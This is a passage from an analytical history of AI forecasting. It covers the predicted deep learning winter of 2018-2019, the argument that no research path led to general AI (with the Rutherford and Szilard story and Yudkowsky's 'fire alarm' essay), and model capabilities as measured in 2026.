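Mathematics allows a direct comparison between language models alone and systems that add search and symbols. In July 2024 DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and a companion program solved a fourth. AlphaProof combined a language model with the kind of search that AlphaZero used, and it wrote its proofs in a formal language so that an ordinary program could check every line. People first had to translate the problems into that language. A year later, language models from DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit, in plain English and with no proof checker.

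The problems were different, so the comparison is rough. But it went the way Bengio would have expected, since the later models reasoned at length without relying on a formal system. Marcus would stress that a proof checker also guarantees that a proof is correct, whereas an expert has to read a proof in English, and language models still make mistakes that look convincing.

Search is harder to assign to a side. Marcus counted AlphaZero's tree search as built-in symbolic machinery, and Sutton named search as one of the two general methods that win in the long run. The success of a network with search therefore supports both views, and both sides can also claim a chatbot that writes and runs its own code.

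Structure still matters most where data are scarce or expensive. A company can collect trillions of words, but it cannot easily collect trillions of attempts at opening locked doors, which may be one reason why household robots have improved much more slowly than chatbots. At Stanford in February 2018, LeCun hesitantly guessed that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. Engineers still use them for medical scans and in small devices that process their own pictures, so his guess will probably prove too early.

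## The deep learning winter predicted in 2018 and 2019

Marcus warned in January 2018 that hype might bring on another AI winter, a collapse in funding and interest after disappointed expectations. Within months others were saying one was already on its way. They were predicting a drop in funding and morale, which left open how far off general AI was. Their prediction is easier to check than most dismissals of the period, because anyone can look up how much investors spent and how many papers researchers published.

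### The two earlier winters

*The prospect of an AI winter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, dates the earlier winters to 1974–1980 and 1987–1993. Other accounts give different dates, because funding declined at different times in different parts of the field.

Machine translation lost its funding first. During the Cold War the American government paid generously for programs to translate Russian, and many scientists thought success was close. In 1966 a committee of seven scientists reported that machines were slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translators. According to Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence*, funding stopped abruptly and the subject virtually disappeared for more than a decade. Funding for neural networks fell next, after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons* in 1969. Readers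 took the book as an account of how little such networks could do, and according to Wikipedia's *AI winter*, major funding was difficult to find until the 1980s.

A 1973 report by James Lighthill led British agencies to cut their AI funding. Many AI programs searched through possible sequences of steps, and Pathmind's *AI winter* summarises his objection that the number of sequences can grow faster than computers improve. With ten choices at each step, ten steps give ten billion sequences, and a computer a thousand times faster can search only three steps further. Around the same time, DARPA ended a large programme on understanding speech, according to *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from Ng's teaching company DeepLearning.AI. Some researchers began to call their work "informatics" or "machine learning" to keep their grants.

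The second AI winter followed a commercial boom. In the 1980s companies bought expert systems, which were programs made of hand-written rules, and ran much of the period's AI on expensive computers built for the programming language Lisp. The rules were hard to maintain because someone had to find and rewrite the affected ones whenever the world changed. Cheap desktop computers then destroyed the market for Lisp machines, and funders cut their support again.

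Research continued on a smaller scale during both winters. Paul Werbos discovered backpropagation when hardly anyone would fund work on neural networks, so a loss of funding is poor evidence that an idea won't work.

### Piekniewski's evidence

On 28 May 2018 Filip Piekniewski, a computer vision researcher, published *AI winter is well on its way* (2018) on his blog. The trade site VentureBeat (2018) reprinted an edited version, and by the autumn the original had drawn nearly a quarter of a million views. Piekniewski admitted that the field looked fine on the surface, with its main conference oversold and companies putting AI in all their press releases, but he saw problems underneath.

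Some of his evidence was very weak. He thought that famous researchers had gone quiet, and offered Ng's average number of tweets per day as an example:

| 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 | 2017 | 2018, to 24 May |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.413 | 0.605 | 0.320 | 0.802 | 0.668 | 0.263 |

The last figure represents about 38 tweets. Ng had tweeted nearly as little in 2015, just before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, so his tweeting rate doesn't show whether a winter or a success is coming. Piekniewski also took LeCun's move from head of research to chief AI scientist at Facebook, and other researchers' meetings with the governments of Canada and France, as signs of a winter. These signs, which he called "body language", were weak evidence.

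His argument about scale was much better. By the time researchers were using 100 times as much computing as AlexNet used in 2012, image networks had more or less stopped improving. OpenAI had just published a graph of the rapid growth in computing behind the largest projects, and Piekniewski thought it showed the opposite of what people claimed, because the results had not grown to match. He asked whether anyone could train a network 1,000 times bigger than AlexNet and get qualitatively better results, and answered "Apparently not".

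OpenAI published GPT-3 exactly two years later, on 28 May 2020. It had nearly 3,000 times as many weights as AlexNet, and it could do things that smaller language models could not. Piekniewski had been writing mainly about images, and he had added that extra computing helps little without roughly ten times more data. He was right about that, but he thought only simulated games could supply so much data in practice, and he overlooked the text on the internet.

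He thought the field needed to replace ordinary deep learning with a paradigm in which a machine learns by predicting everything it is about to perceive, and he had proposed a design of this kind, the Predictive Vision Model. Language models learn in a similar way, by predicting the next word, and this method allowed deep learning to keep growing, contrary to his prediction.

Piekniewski's strongest evidence came from self-driving cars. Nvidia had promoted training one network to turn camera images directly into driving, but its test car couldn't go ten miles in California without a person taking over. Tesla had promised an autonomous drive across the United States, but in May 2018 its Autopilot could not recognise a traffic light or get around a roundabout. That March an Uber test car had killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software spent several seconds trying to identify what its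 sensors had detected. Piekniewski argued that a human driver avoids an obstacle by reflex and identifies it afterwards. Evolution has sharpened such reflexes over a very long time, and people can't easily describe them or turn them into training labels.

### A forecast without a date

Piekniewski compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, saying it was almost certain to come at some point but impossible to time. He had "no idea" how deep it would be or what would follow, but thought it was coming "perhaps sooner rather than later", a forecast that could never be proved wrong.

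Nine days later, in *AI winter addendum* (2018), he predicted more specifically that each death caused by a self-driving car, and each start-up that quietly folded, would halve the number of venture capitalists likely to invest in AI. The winter would become "official" only when nobody was left to buy, long after early-stage funding had dried up.

He surely didn't mean the halving literally, since ten such events would leave one investor in a thousand. But his claim that funding would dry up can be tested, and the early figures went against it. Venture funds put $9.3 billion into AI start-ups in 2018, the year of the Arizona crash, over 70% more than in 2017. He could answer that investors react slowly, and he had already called hype a lagging indicator. That is a sensible view of bubbles, but it also meant that neither full nor empty conference halls could count as evidence against him.

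In an update that October, *AI winter* (Piekniewski, 2018), he added more evidence. Tesla had dropped its "full self-driving" option from the menu as too confusing, two years after announcing it. Waymo's cars near Phoenix had trouble with left turns and with merging onto a freeway. A source at General Motors told Reuters that "nothing is on schedule" at Cruise, the company's self-driving unit. Rethink Robotics, one of Brooks's companies, had closed. Chollet had tweeted that about a hundred times as many people worked on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest in five years.

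Parts of the update were soon outdated. Piekniewski wrote that Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that had defeated DeepMind's programs, was still unsolved, but on 1 November he added a note that OpenAI had solved it. He was also "pretty certain" that "software 2.0" would collapse as expert systems had. Andrej Karpathy, Tesla's AI director, used this term for programs that people train rather than write, a category that includes language models.

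### The press and the conference in Vancouver

Journalists picked up the theme in the summer of 2018. Popular Science listed the dates for fully autonomous cars (2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford) and quoted Andrew Moore, dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon University. He calculated that launching in the early 2020s would require safety drivers to intervene over 60% less often every year. The actual improvement was 20% in some years and under 10% in others. Reducing interventions to a tenth of their starting level takes two and a half years at 60% a year, but more than ten years at 20%.

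Bloomberg's *Artificial Intelligence Research Might Have Hit a Wall* reassured readers who feared the singularity that, according to some leading experts, research might have stalled. Axios' *A reality check for AI hubris* (2019) reported a different complaint, that deep learning had drawn effort away from ideas AI might need to match a child. This was also Marcus's largest fear, and it concerned how funding was allocated rather than whether it would run out.

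In December 2019 about 13,000 people came to Vancouver for NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, where The Gradient (2019) counted 1,428 accepted papers. Banks and technology companies interviewed job candidates in nearby hotel suites. Yet Kahn (2019), in *The emerging disconnect between business and academic interests in A.I*, found many researchers gloomy. Speakers complained that their systems could not learn a task from a few examples or use common sense. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google compared the field to "the dog who caught the car", because deep learning had quickly solved some old problems but did not seem well suited to many of the rest. Mind Matters' *Just a light frost—or AI winter?* quotes the remark as an admission that the end was near, which is much more than he said. The site campaigns against the idea that machines could have minds.

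Kahn expected companies to go on refining data-hungry systems for narrow jobs while researchers turned to more human-like learning. If the researchers succeeded, he suggested, enormous models might come to seem "a weird, brief eddy" in the history of AI. Instead, companies and researchers both pursued enormous models, and those models could learn new tasks from a handful of examples, an ability the speakers had said was missing. Bengio, one of a hopeful minority in Vancouver, pointed to attention, a mechanism that lets a network weigh which parts of its input matter most and that is the core of the transformer.

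In a contest at the conference to train a program to mine a diamond in the video game Minecraft, all 660 teams failed. But each had only one graphics chip, four days of training and 1,000 hours of recorded play, so it was hard to tell whether the methods or these limits caused the failure.

### Pesenti on the price of progress

In an interview with Wired shortly before the conference, Jerome Pesenti, who ran AI at Facebook, warned of a slowdown. Mic's *Artificial intelligence development is starting to slow down* quotes him as saying that the cost of top experiments was rising tenfold every year and had reached seven figures. It was "not going to go to nine or 10 figures", he said, because "nobody can afford that." He thought deep learning worked best when people scaled it up, but worried that they would soon be unable to pay for it. He added that in many ways the field had already hit the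 wall.

He was right that the growth could not last. At ten times a year, an experiment that cost $1 million in 2019 would have cost $1 trillion in 2025. But his ceiling was much too low. In 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that training GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. A company can afford more when it expects to earn more, and in 2019 few people expected a language model to earn much.

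Pesenti disliked the term "artificial general intelligence" (Fortune, 2020), although LeCun had founded Facebook's laboratory with the explicit goal of human-like intelligence. After leaving the company, Pesenti said in another interview, Weights & Biases' *Jerome Pesenti — Large Language Models, PyTorch, and Meta*, that he was excited about the progress of language models but still sceptical of the term.

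### Autumn instead of winter

Many of the people closest to the research expected something milder than a collapse. In the BBC's *Researchers*, from January 2020, Verena Rieser of Heriot-Watt University described "a general feeling of plateau", and Noel Sharkey of Sheffield University preferred the term "AI autumn". Bengio thought companies that stood to gain had overhyped AI. Neil Lawrence of Cambridge thought the field was still in its "wonder years". Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's vice president of research, said the next decade would bring new efforts to make AI systems more general, partly by building on methods that already worked. His description best fits what followed, though he had an obvious interest in optimism. In March 2020, seven experts discussed the talk of a winter for AIhub (2020), with Michael Jordan's 2018 essay as one starting point.

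*AI Winter Sets In* makes the fullest case against a collapse, arguing that AI was earning significant revenue, that research depended less than ever on governments, and that researchers knew deep learning's weaknesses and were working on them. The point about governments is the most persuasive. In the 1970s a critical report could lead a few agencies to stop funding research, but by 2019 no small group of officials could cut off the field's funding.

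Piekniewski had already answered the argument from revenue in his addendum, writing that AI's current earnings did not matter because a winter comes when returns fall short of investors' expectations, however large those returns are. The logic is good, but it applies mainly to companies that depend on investors' money. He conceded in the same post that Google could pay for Waymo for as long as it had money, and he expected it to do so for another ten years unless a car killed somebody. This exception turned out to be very important, because Google and Facebook could fund research from their profits whatever happened to start-ups, and Alphabet kept funding DeepMind, which had cost it $570 million.

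The Economist was more critical of the technology but less worried about funding. In *An understanding of AI's limitations is starting to sink in*, a June 2020 article that Brooks later used to score one of his forecasts, Cross wrote that self-driving cars "may never arrive at all" and that chatbots had only a shallow appearance of understanding, which would limit their usefulness. He reported that 40% of European AI start-ups in one survey did not seem to use any AI. But he thought a full winter unlikely because so many people already used the technology, and wrote of "an autumnal breeze" instead. He was right about the winter, though he published his judgement of chatbots a few weeks after GPT-3 appeared.

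### The money, the papers and the jobs

*The prospect of an AI winter* defines a winter as a fall of at least half in yearly global investment in AI. No such fall has happened since 2018. Venture funding rose from under $5.5 billion in 2017 to $9.3 billion in 2018. British investment in AI reached a record in 2019, according to figures that Verdict cited alongside the BBC's story about a winter. The closest thing to a winter came in 2022, when private investment fell about 27% to $91.9 billion, according to Stanford University's AI Index. (The index counts more kinds of deal than the venture figures, so the two are not directly comparable.) Investment rose again after ChatGPT came out that November. By 2025 the largest technology companies were spending hundreds of billions of dollars a year on data centres and chips, and planned to spend more in 2026.

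The number of papers accepted at NeurIPS also grew, from 1,428 in 2019 to more than 5,000 in 2025. More papers need not mean faster progress, but the number would fall in a winter.

The economist Robin Hanson made one of the few forecasts with both a number and a deadline. Bayesian Investor (2019) reports in *Another AI Winter?* that Hanson predicted a 20% fall in DeepMind's staff within a year, but warns that this wording is not exact. DeepMind ended that year with AlphaFold's breakthrough, which does not suggest the laboratory was in decline.

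Piekniewski was right about cars, at least for several years. In January 2023 Brooks reported that none of the industry's dated predictions on his list had come true, even late. Uber had paid Aurora to take over its self-driving unit, and Lyft had transferred its own to Toyota. Costs also rose, as Piekniewski and Pesenti expected. But Piekniewski wrongly assumed that trouble with cars would end investment in the rest of AI. He had called autonomous vehicles the focal point of AI investment, which was reasonable in 2018. Investors did not treat AI as a single investment, however, and those disappointed by cars could put their money into language models.

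Piekniewski has conceded only that the bust was taking longer than he had anticipated. He wrote this in May 2021 in *Ai mid 2021. Self driving car meets reality*, adding that he was "still pretty convinced" it would come. He thought the deep learning hype was "deflating pretty strongly". ChatGPT was released 18 months later. In the same post he made an optimistic forecast, that AI had a good chance of eliminating the job of cashier, which his employer, Accel Robotics, was working on, but most shops still have cashiers.

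A later post, *Farcical Self-Delusion*, restates his thesis that AI does not understand physical reality well enough to be trusted with decisions that put lives at risk. This is a better claim than the winter forecast because it concerns what AI can do rather than what investors will think. Waymo's driverless taxis are at least partial evidence against it.

### Warnings of a bubble

People still predict a collapse. *The prospect of an AI winter* summarises the argument of William Eden, who saw "a classic bubble scenario" because AI systems were unreliable and hard to understand, hardware would limit their improvement, and they would not make enough money. The post gives only a 5% chance of a winter by 2030. Marcus was far more confident. In *Why the collapse of the Generative AI bubble may be imminent*, he wrote that he had just told an editor the bubble would burst in 2025, but now expected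 it in "days or weeks". There was no collapse by the end of 2025, so he was wrong on both dates, though unlike Piekniewski he had given dates.

Piekniewski thought that the technology was stuck and that investors would pull their money out when they noticed. Eden makes a similar case, but much of the current worry would apply even if the technology works. Millions of people use language models, but it is unclear whether they will ever pay enough to cover the cost of the data centres. Piekniewski already made this argument in his addendum, in the passage about returns and expectations. It is stronger now than in 2018 because the sums are much larger.

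Fenollosa (2025) argues in *The end of the winters* that even if the bubble burst, another winter would not follow. This seems right about the products, since people who write programs with a language model would hardly stop because its maker's shares had fallen. Research might suffer more, because progress has depended on larger and larger training runs, as Pesenti pointed out, and a crash that made them unaffordable could delay general AI by years. Such a delay would not show that deep learning cannot produce general AI, just as the lean years after *Perceptrons* did not show that neural networks could not work.

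## The argument that no known research path led to general AI

A collapse in funding would only have delayed general AI. Many of the people who put it decades or centuries away had a more direct reason, which was that nobody knew how to build it. Ng saw no "realistic path" from his own work to dangerous AI, as he said in the Splinter interview, and Kai-Fu Lee wrote that general AI had no clear engineering route. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

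1. General AI needs certain abilities, such as common sense, planning and learning from a few examples.
2. No known method gives a machine those abilities.
3. New methods take a long time to discover.
4. General AI is therefore far off.

### Out of sight or far away

The first two steps support only the weak conclusion that nobody can see general AI coming or say when it will arrive. To conclude that it will not arrive soon, a speaker also has to show that the missing discoveries will be slow. People often moved from the first conclusion to the second without noticing.

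The computer scientist Jaron Lanier put the weak form well in a talk for the website Edge, *The Myth Of AI* (Lanier, 2014). He was objecting to people who expected to understand the brain soon because research was speeding up. Speed is no guide to the date of arrival, he argued, if nobody knows how far there is to go. This is an equally good objection to anyone who says the journey will take centuries. Yet in the same talk he told people not to worry about an AI program running killer drones, because no program was good enough "for the time being". (His larger point was that the drones would be dangerous whoever or whatever controlled them.)

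A 2016 report from AI100, a Stanford project on the future of AI, said that superhuman robots were neither "on the horizon" nor "probably even possible". The first claim was reasonable, since no such robots were in sight in 2016. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), Russell wrote that the report offered no evidence for the second claim. He compared it to leading cancer biologists announcing that they had always known there would never be a cure.

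The history of AI provides the best evidence that discoveries are slow. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks estimates that a research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and that neural networks took about sixty. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of a neuron in 1943. A recognisably modern version followed in 1960, deep networks took over image labelling in 2012, and large language models came about a decade later.

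But Brooks counts from the early papers, and by 2017 nearly all of that time had already passed. Forecasting from his figures requires knowing which existing ideas will matter and how far along they are, and someone who sees no path to general AI knows neither.

### What Rutherford ruled out

Russell usually answered the strong form of the argument with the story of Rutherford and Szilard. In 2014, in the online discussion of Lanier's talk, he used it to argue that the crucial insight might come hours after an expert's denial, not centuries later as Brooks had suggested. In their 2016 reply to Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell concluded from the story that it is better to anticipate human ingenuity than to underestimate it. Both versions leave out details that make the story a less clear example.

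Rutherford's laboratory had a machine that fired protons at lithium. Badash, Hodes and Tiddens (1986), in *Nuclear Fission*, report that about one proton in 100 million split a nucleus, releasing some 17 million electron volts. If every proton carried a million electron volts, the machine used 100 trillion electron volts per split, about six million times the energy released. A better machine might have reduced the loss, but nobody could see how one would ever produce more energy than it used.

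Accounts of what Rutherford said in September 1933 differ. Badash and colleagues quote him as calling it moonshine to say that people could use atomic energy "with the means at present at our disposal and with our present knowledge". In the Times report, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23* (2011), he applied the word to "anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of the atoms", with no mention of present knowledge. The first, weaker claim was true, but the stronger one was false within ten years.

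Rutherford may not have believed the strong form of this claim. Around 1930 he took aside the secretary of Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence and told him that experiments on the nucleus might one day matter to the country's defence. In a January 1936 lecture he said that slow neutrons opened up new possibilities, if somebody could find a way to produce them in quantity using little energy. The historian John Jenkin, whose argument Backreaction summarises, thinks Rutherford deliberately played down atomic energy because he dreaded the weapon it would lead to. This is hard to prove, but it is a reason to be wary of treating an eminent scientist's statements to newspapers as forecasts.

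### What Szilard had the next day

Szilard's idea removed the need for a machine that kept firing projectiles. A neutron has no electric charge, so the nucleus does not repel it. If an atom split by one neutron gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, which would give off four neutrons, and so on. After 80 doublings there would be about 10²⁴ neutrons, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium.

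Szilard did not know of any element that behaved like this. The historian Alex Wellerstein, who examined Szilard's 1934 patent application on his blog Restricted Data, calls its details "kind of a confused mess". The main example passes neutrons back and forth between carbon and beryllium, and depends on pairs of neutrons bound together, which nobody had observed. The reaction would not have grown. Wellerstein concludes that it was reasonable to dismiss Szilard in 1934 or 1935, though one reader defended him by pointing out that Rutherford had proposed such bound neutrons in 1920.

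Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann supplied the missing piece in December 1938, when they found barium in uranium that they had bombarded with neutrons, which meant that the uranium atom had split. They weren't looking for a source of power, and they called their conclusion a drastic step against all previous experience in nuclear physics. Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for five years, so he saw at once that this made one possible. The first one ran on 2 December 1942, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Anniversary*.

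The idea came within hours of Rutherford's denial, a material that might work was found five years later, and nothing worked until nine years after the denial. Russell's point still holds, because nine years is far less than Rutherford's remark would have led anyone to expect. But the popular version, in which one man refuted another in a single day, leaves out most of what had to happen.

The experts of the 1930s were also more divided than the story suggests. Einstein's doubts made a headline in Pittsburgh in 1934, and in 1936, three years before fission became news, Niels Bohr said that useful energy from the nucleus seemed more remote the more physicists learned. Lev Landau was more optimistic. He said in 1934 that if somebody found a reaction started by neutrons that released more neutrons, "one is all set", which was more useful than predicting a date because it described exactly what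 was missing.

Vladimir Vernadsky, a Russian mineralogist, had been the most careful of them. In 1922 he wrote that people would certainly gain control of atomic energy, whether in the near future or in a century, and that scientists should consider now what their discoveries might do. He accepted that nobody could predict when this would happen, and took that as a reason to prepare.

### Paths that never appeared

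People remember Rutherford's "moonshine" remark because atomic energy arrived. A writer in UnHerd asks what an educated layperson of the 1930s should have believed when Frederick Soddy, a distinguished chemist, expected atomic weapons and Rutherford didn't. Soddy was right about the weapons, but in 1903 he had also suggested that the Earth might be a storehouse of explosives waiting for a detonator, and people don't cite that as evidence of his foresight.

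The history of technology contains plenty of cases in which nobody saw a path and none came. A fairer list than Rutherford and the Wright brothers would include some of them:

| What people hoped for | What stood in the way | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Powered flight, 1901 | Wilbur Wright thought it was fifty years off | He and his brother flew in 1903 |
| Cars that run on radium, 1903 | Radium was scarce and released its energy very slowly | Nobody built one |
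| Power from fusing hydrogen, 1920 | Nobody could reproduce conditions inside a star | Bombs in the 1950s, but still no power station |
| Power from splitting atoms, 1933 | Nobody knew an element that would sustain the reaction | A reactor in 1942 |

Fusion is the most instructive example. In 1922 the physicist Francis Aston, an expert working from good measurements, calculated that the hydrogen in a pint of water could drive the liner *Mauretania* across the Atlantic and back. A century later, nobody can buy electricity made by fusion. Some people who correctly predicted a technology still misjudged the order of events. In 1924 J. B. S. Haldane thought that people would release useful energy from the atom only after travelling to the Moon, but the first reactor ran 27 years before the Moon landing.

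A list like this can't give a usable success rate, because whoever compiles it decides which hopes to count. But it does show that people said "we can't see how" about both the successes and the failures, so the objection is a poor way to tell them apart.

Rutherford reassured a friend that if atomic disintegration were feasible, "it should have happened long ago on this ancient planet". The blog post *Don't Worry* explains that this argument covers only natural conditions, which engineers can change, for instance by slowing neutrons down or concentrating a rare kind of uranium. (A natural chain reaction had run in uranium deposits in Gabon nearly two billion years ago, but nobody knew this until 1972.) Similarly, a list of what AI systems could not do in 2017 was good evidence about systems trained in those ways on those amounts of data, but much weaker evidence about systems that engineers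 had not yet tried to build. Physicists can rule out perpetual motion because a law forbids it under any conditions, but no sceptic of the period had such a law for general AI.

### Waiting for an alarm

The weak form of the argument holds that nobody can see general AI coming. Many people concluded that work on its dangers should wait until somebody could. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at MIRI, argued against waiting in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence*, which MIRI announced in its *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017).

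He begins with a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley let smoke drift into a room where students were filling in a questionnaire. Students sitting alone reported the smoke 75% of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored it did so only 10% of the time. In five of eight groups of three real students, nobody reacted, even when the smoke made them cough. Each saw that the others looked calm and stayed calm too. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke coming from under a door, but it solves this problem because everybody knows that everybody else has heard it, so people can leave without looking foolish.

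Yudkowsky expected many signs of progress toward general AI but none that would settle whether it was near, because some people would always say that the task had turned out to be easier than it looked. He also argued that researchers' sense of not knowing how to build general AI is no guide to when it will arrive, since they feel the same way fifty years before a breakthrough and two years before it. He gives the example of Wilbur Wright, who said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away and flew in 1903. He also cites Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he built the reactor that proved it could.

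He added two reasons why working researchers in particular misjudge how long a breakthrough will take. Its timing depends on what the best-informed people know, and nearly everyone else knows less. Researchers also judge difficulty by their current tools. He roughly estimated that one graduate student could do in a week what the whole field could barely do five years earlier, but the leading projects always feel hard because they are at the limit of the tools available at the time.

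Yudkowsky's most telling evidence comes from a panel of famous researchers who had been agreeing that general AI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One named a robot that puts away clean dishes without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90% on Winograd schemas, which are pronoun puzzles on which the best result was then 50 to 60%. Etzioni later chose these puzzles as a warning sign.

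Yudkowsky thought the silence showed how little the panel's confidence rested on any model of progress. He was probably right, but both answers seem to have been good forecasts. OpenAI's GPT-2 scored about 71% on the puzzles in February 2019, and another network scored about 90% that summer. The second forecast therefore held by only a few months, and would have failed if it had covered another year. One accurate two-year forecast about a narrow test is not a good reason to trust the same experts on general AI fifty years ahead.

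The essay has held up unevenly. Yudkowsky predicted that no sign short of general AI itself would produce agreement, and in late 2026 experts still disagree about how close it is and even about whether it has arrived. He also predicted that the heads of major laboratories would still be writing articles against alarm shortly before the end. Some prominent researchers still write such articles, but the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the 2023 statement on extinction. Finally, he assumed that a machine that seemed smart in conversation would already be general AI. A later reader asked whether ChatGPT therefore counted. Most researchers would say no, so conversational ability gave more warning than he had expected.

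ChatGPT may have been the closest thing to an alarm so far. It made the subject respectable in ordinary conversation and in parliaments, and researchers' forecasts moved much earlier around the time it appeared. But people didn't agree on what to do, and that agreement was what Yudkowsky cared about in an alarm. He suggested that anyone who insisted on working on the problem later should spend a couple of hours every six months devising the best plan then available for making general AI safe, and publish it, however bad it was.

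### How much a missing path should count

The lack of a known path is still some evidence that general AI was not near. One reader, who thought general AI was further off than Yudkowsky did, replied that his argument was not probabilistic enough. Looking for something and finding no sign of it is weak evidence that it isn't there, and how weak depends on how often people would find no sign if it were there.

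A calculation with invented numbers shows this. Suppose that general AI arrives within ten years in 200 of 1,000 worlds where AI has reached its 2017 stage, a prior chance of 20%. Experts may fail to see a path even when general AI is that close, so suppose that they see none in 60% of those 200 worlds, or 120. In the other 800, where general AI is further off, suppose that they see none in 95%, or 760. Experts therefore see no path in 880 worlds, and general AI arrives within ten years in 120 of these. Their seeing no path has lowered the chance from 20% to about 14%.

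The result depends mostly on one of the assumptions:

| Chance that experts see no path when general AI is under ten years away | Chance of general AI within ten years, if they see none |
|---|---|
| 10% | about 3% |
| 60% | about 14% |
| 95% | 20%, unchanged |

Anyone who holds the strong form is in effect choosing the top row, in which experts nearly always see a big development coming a decade ahead. This does sometimes happen. Engineers could describe a route to the Moon years before anyone went, and chess programs improved so steadily that people could foresee the defeat of the world champion. Flight and fission belong nearer the bottom row. General AI seems more like fission than like the Moon landing, because in 2017 it needed new ideas as well as money and engineering, but this is a judgement that doesn't follow from the calculation.

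A prior of 20% follows from a fairly sceptical view, though it may look alarmist. Another reader of the essay described rolling a 20-sided die until a 1 comes up. The expected wait is 20 rolls, and it is still 20 rolls just before the 1 appears. Breakthroughs that nobody can foresee behave somewhat like this. If general AI had a 1-in-50 chance of arriving each year, a person could truthfully say that it was about fifty years away on average, but the chance of its arriving within ten years would be about 18% (1 − 0.98¹⁰). If it had not arrived a year later, the person's estimate would still be fifty years.

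Whether 14% is low depends on the event. Szilard took his worry about chain reactions to the physicist Isidor Rabi, who asked Fermi about it. Fermi first answered "Nuts!" When Rabi asked what he meant, Fermi said there was a remote possibility, then put it at 10%. According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, Rabi objected that 10% was not remote. Yudkowsky's "90% confidence" that it was impossible is apparently the same estimate stated in reverse, which sounds much worse. Events with a 10% chance happen one time in ten, so the reactor does not prove that Fermi's estimate was bad, and a sensible government would act on a 10% chance.

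### June 2017

Most of the dismissals of 2017 to 2019 appeared after the publication of the transformer, the design that today's systems build on. "Attention Is All You Need", published by a Google team in June 2017, presented the transformer as a better way to translate between languages and made no claim about general intelligence. The team trained its larger model in three and a half days on eight graphics chips, and hoped to apply the design to images, sound and video.

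The transformer depends on attention. To interpret the word "it" in the sentence about the trophy and the suitcase, the network scores the other words for relevance, converts the scores into shares that add up to 100%, and mixes the information from those words in those proportions. If "trophy" scored 2, "suitcase" scored 0 and there were no other words, "trophy" would get a share of e² ÷ (e² + 1), or about 88%, and "suitcase" would get about 12%. Older language networks read one word after another, so each step had to wait for the one before. A transformer compares all the words at once, so many chips can share the work of training.

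The transformer looked like a gain in speed, and few people expected it to lead to anything more. Its importance became clear only when researchers trained it to predict ordinary text and kept making it larger. GPT-2 was one sign of this in 2019, though critics understandably noticed its mistakes first.

An experiment that opens a research path can look much like one that doesn't at the time, and physics had a close precedent. When Fermi's group in Rome fired neutrons at uranium in the mid-1930s, some of the atoms split, but the group mistook the products for new elements heavier than uranium. The effect Szilard needed for a chain reaction was in published results for over four years before it was identified.

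The precedent offers limited support because physicists know that fission was the right path from the reactor having run, while nobody knows yet whether transformers lead to general AI. It is also hard to judge from transformers whether Ng was right that human-level AI needed "significantly different algorithms". The transformer was a new design, but it is still trained with backpropagation, as AlexNet was. The reader who objected to Yudkowsky's reasoning made a claim that will be easier to check. She was confident that nobody would build general AI within five to ten years using only concepts in papers published by 2017. The ten-year period ends in autumn 2027.

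### What general models do in late 2026

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, reports a "time horizon" for each one, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives about three and a half minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) puts an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

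A model with a 16-hour horizon fails half of the tasks of that length, and most of the tasks are programming and similar computer work with a clear test of success. A 16-hour result therefore does not mean that the model could do two days of an office worker's job, where goals are vague and other people keep changing them. METR says its current tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, and in March 2026 it corrected an error that had raised recent values by up to a fifth.

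Scores on mathematics tests rose even faster. The best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of very hard problems maintained by Epoch AI, was about 5% in July 2025. By September 2026 GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared that the set could no longer distinguish the best models, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* The two scores are not for quite the same problems, because Epoch had meanwhile found errors in 42% of FrontierMath and published a corrected version, but the corrections could not account for most of the rise.

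Outside researchers have found weaker results on work that has no answer key. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, which MIT Sloan described in September 2026, found that AI tools raised programmers' activity by as much as 180% but the number of software releases by only 30%. In terms of the four steps, general models now have many of the abilities that the sceptics listed, but they are least dependable at deciding what is worth doing and whether they have done it well.

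### Whether language models are the path

Some of the sceptics who said in 2017 that nobody could see a path to general AI now say that everybody is on the wrong one. LeCun calls language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (September 2026), and he wants machines that learn how the physical world works from video and other sensory data. Marcus still thinks that networks need symbols and disputes that GPT-6 Astra is general AI. Both men are making a narrower and better version of the no-path argument, because they object to a particular method. If that method stalls while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on it, everyone will be able to see that it has stalled.

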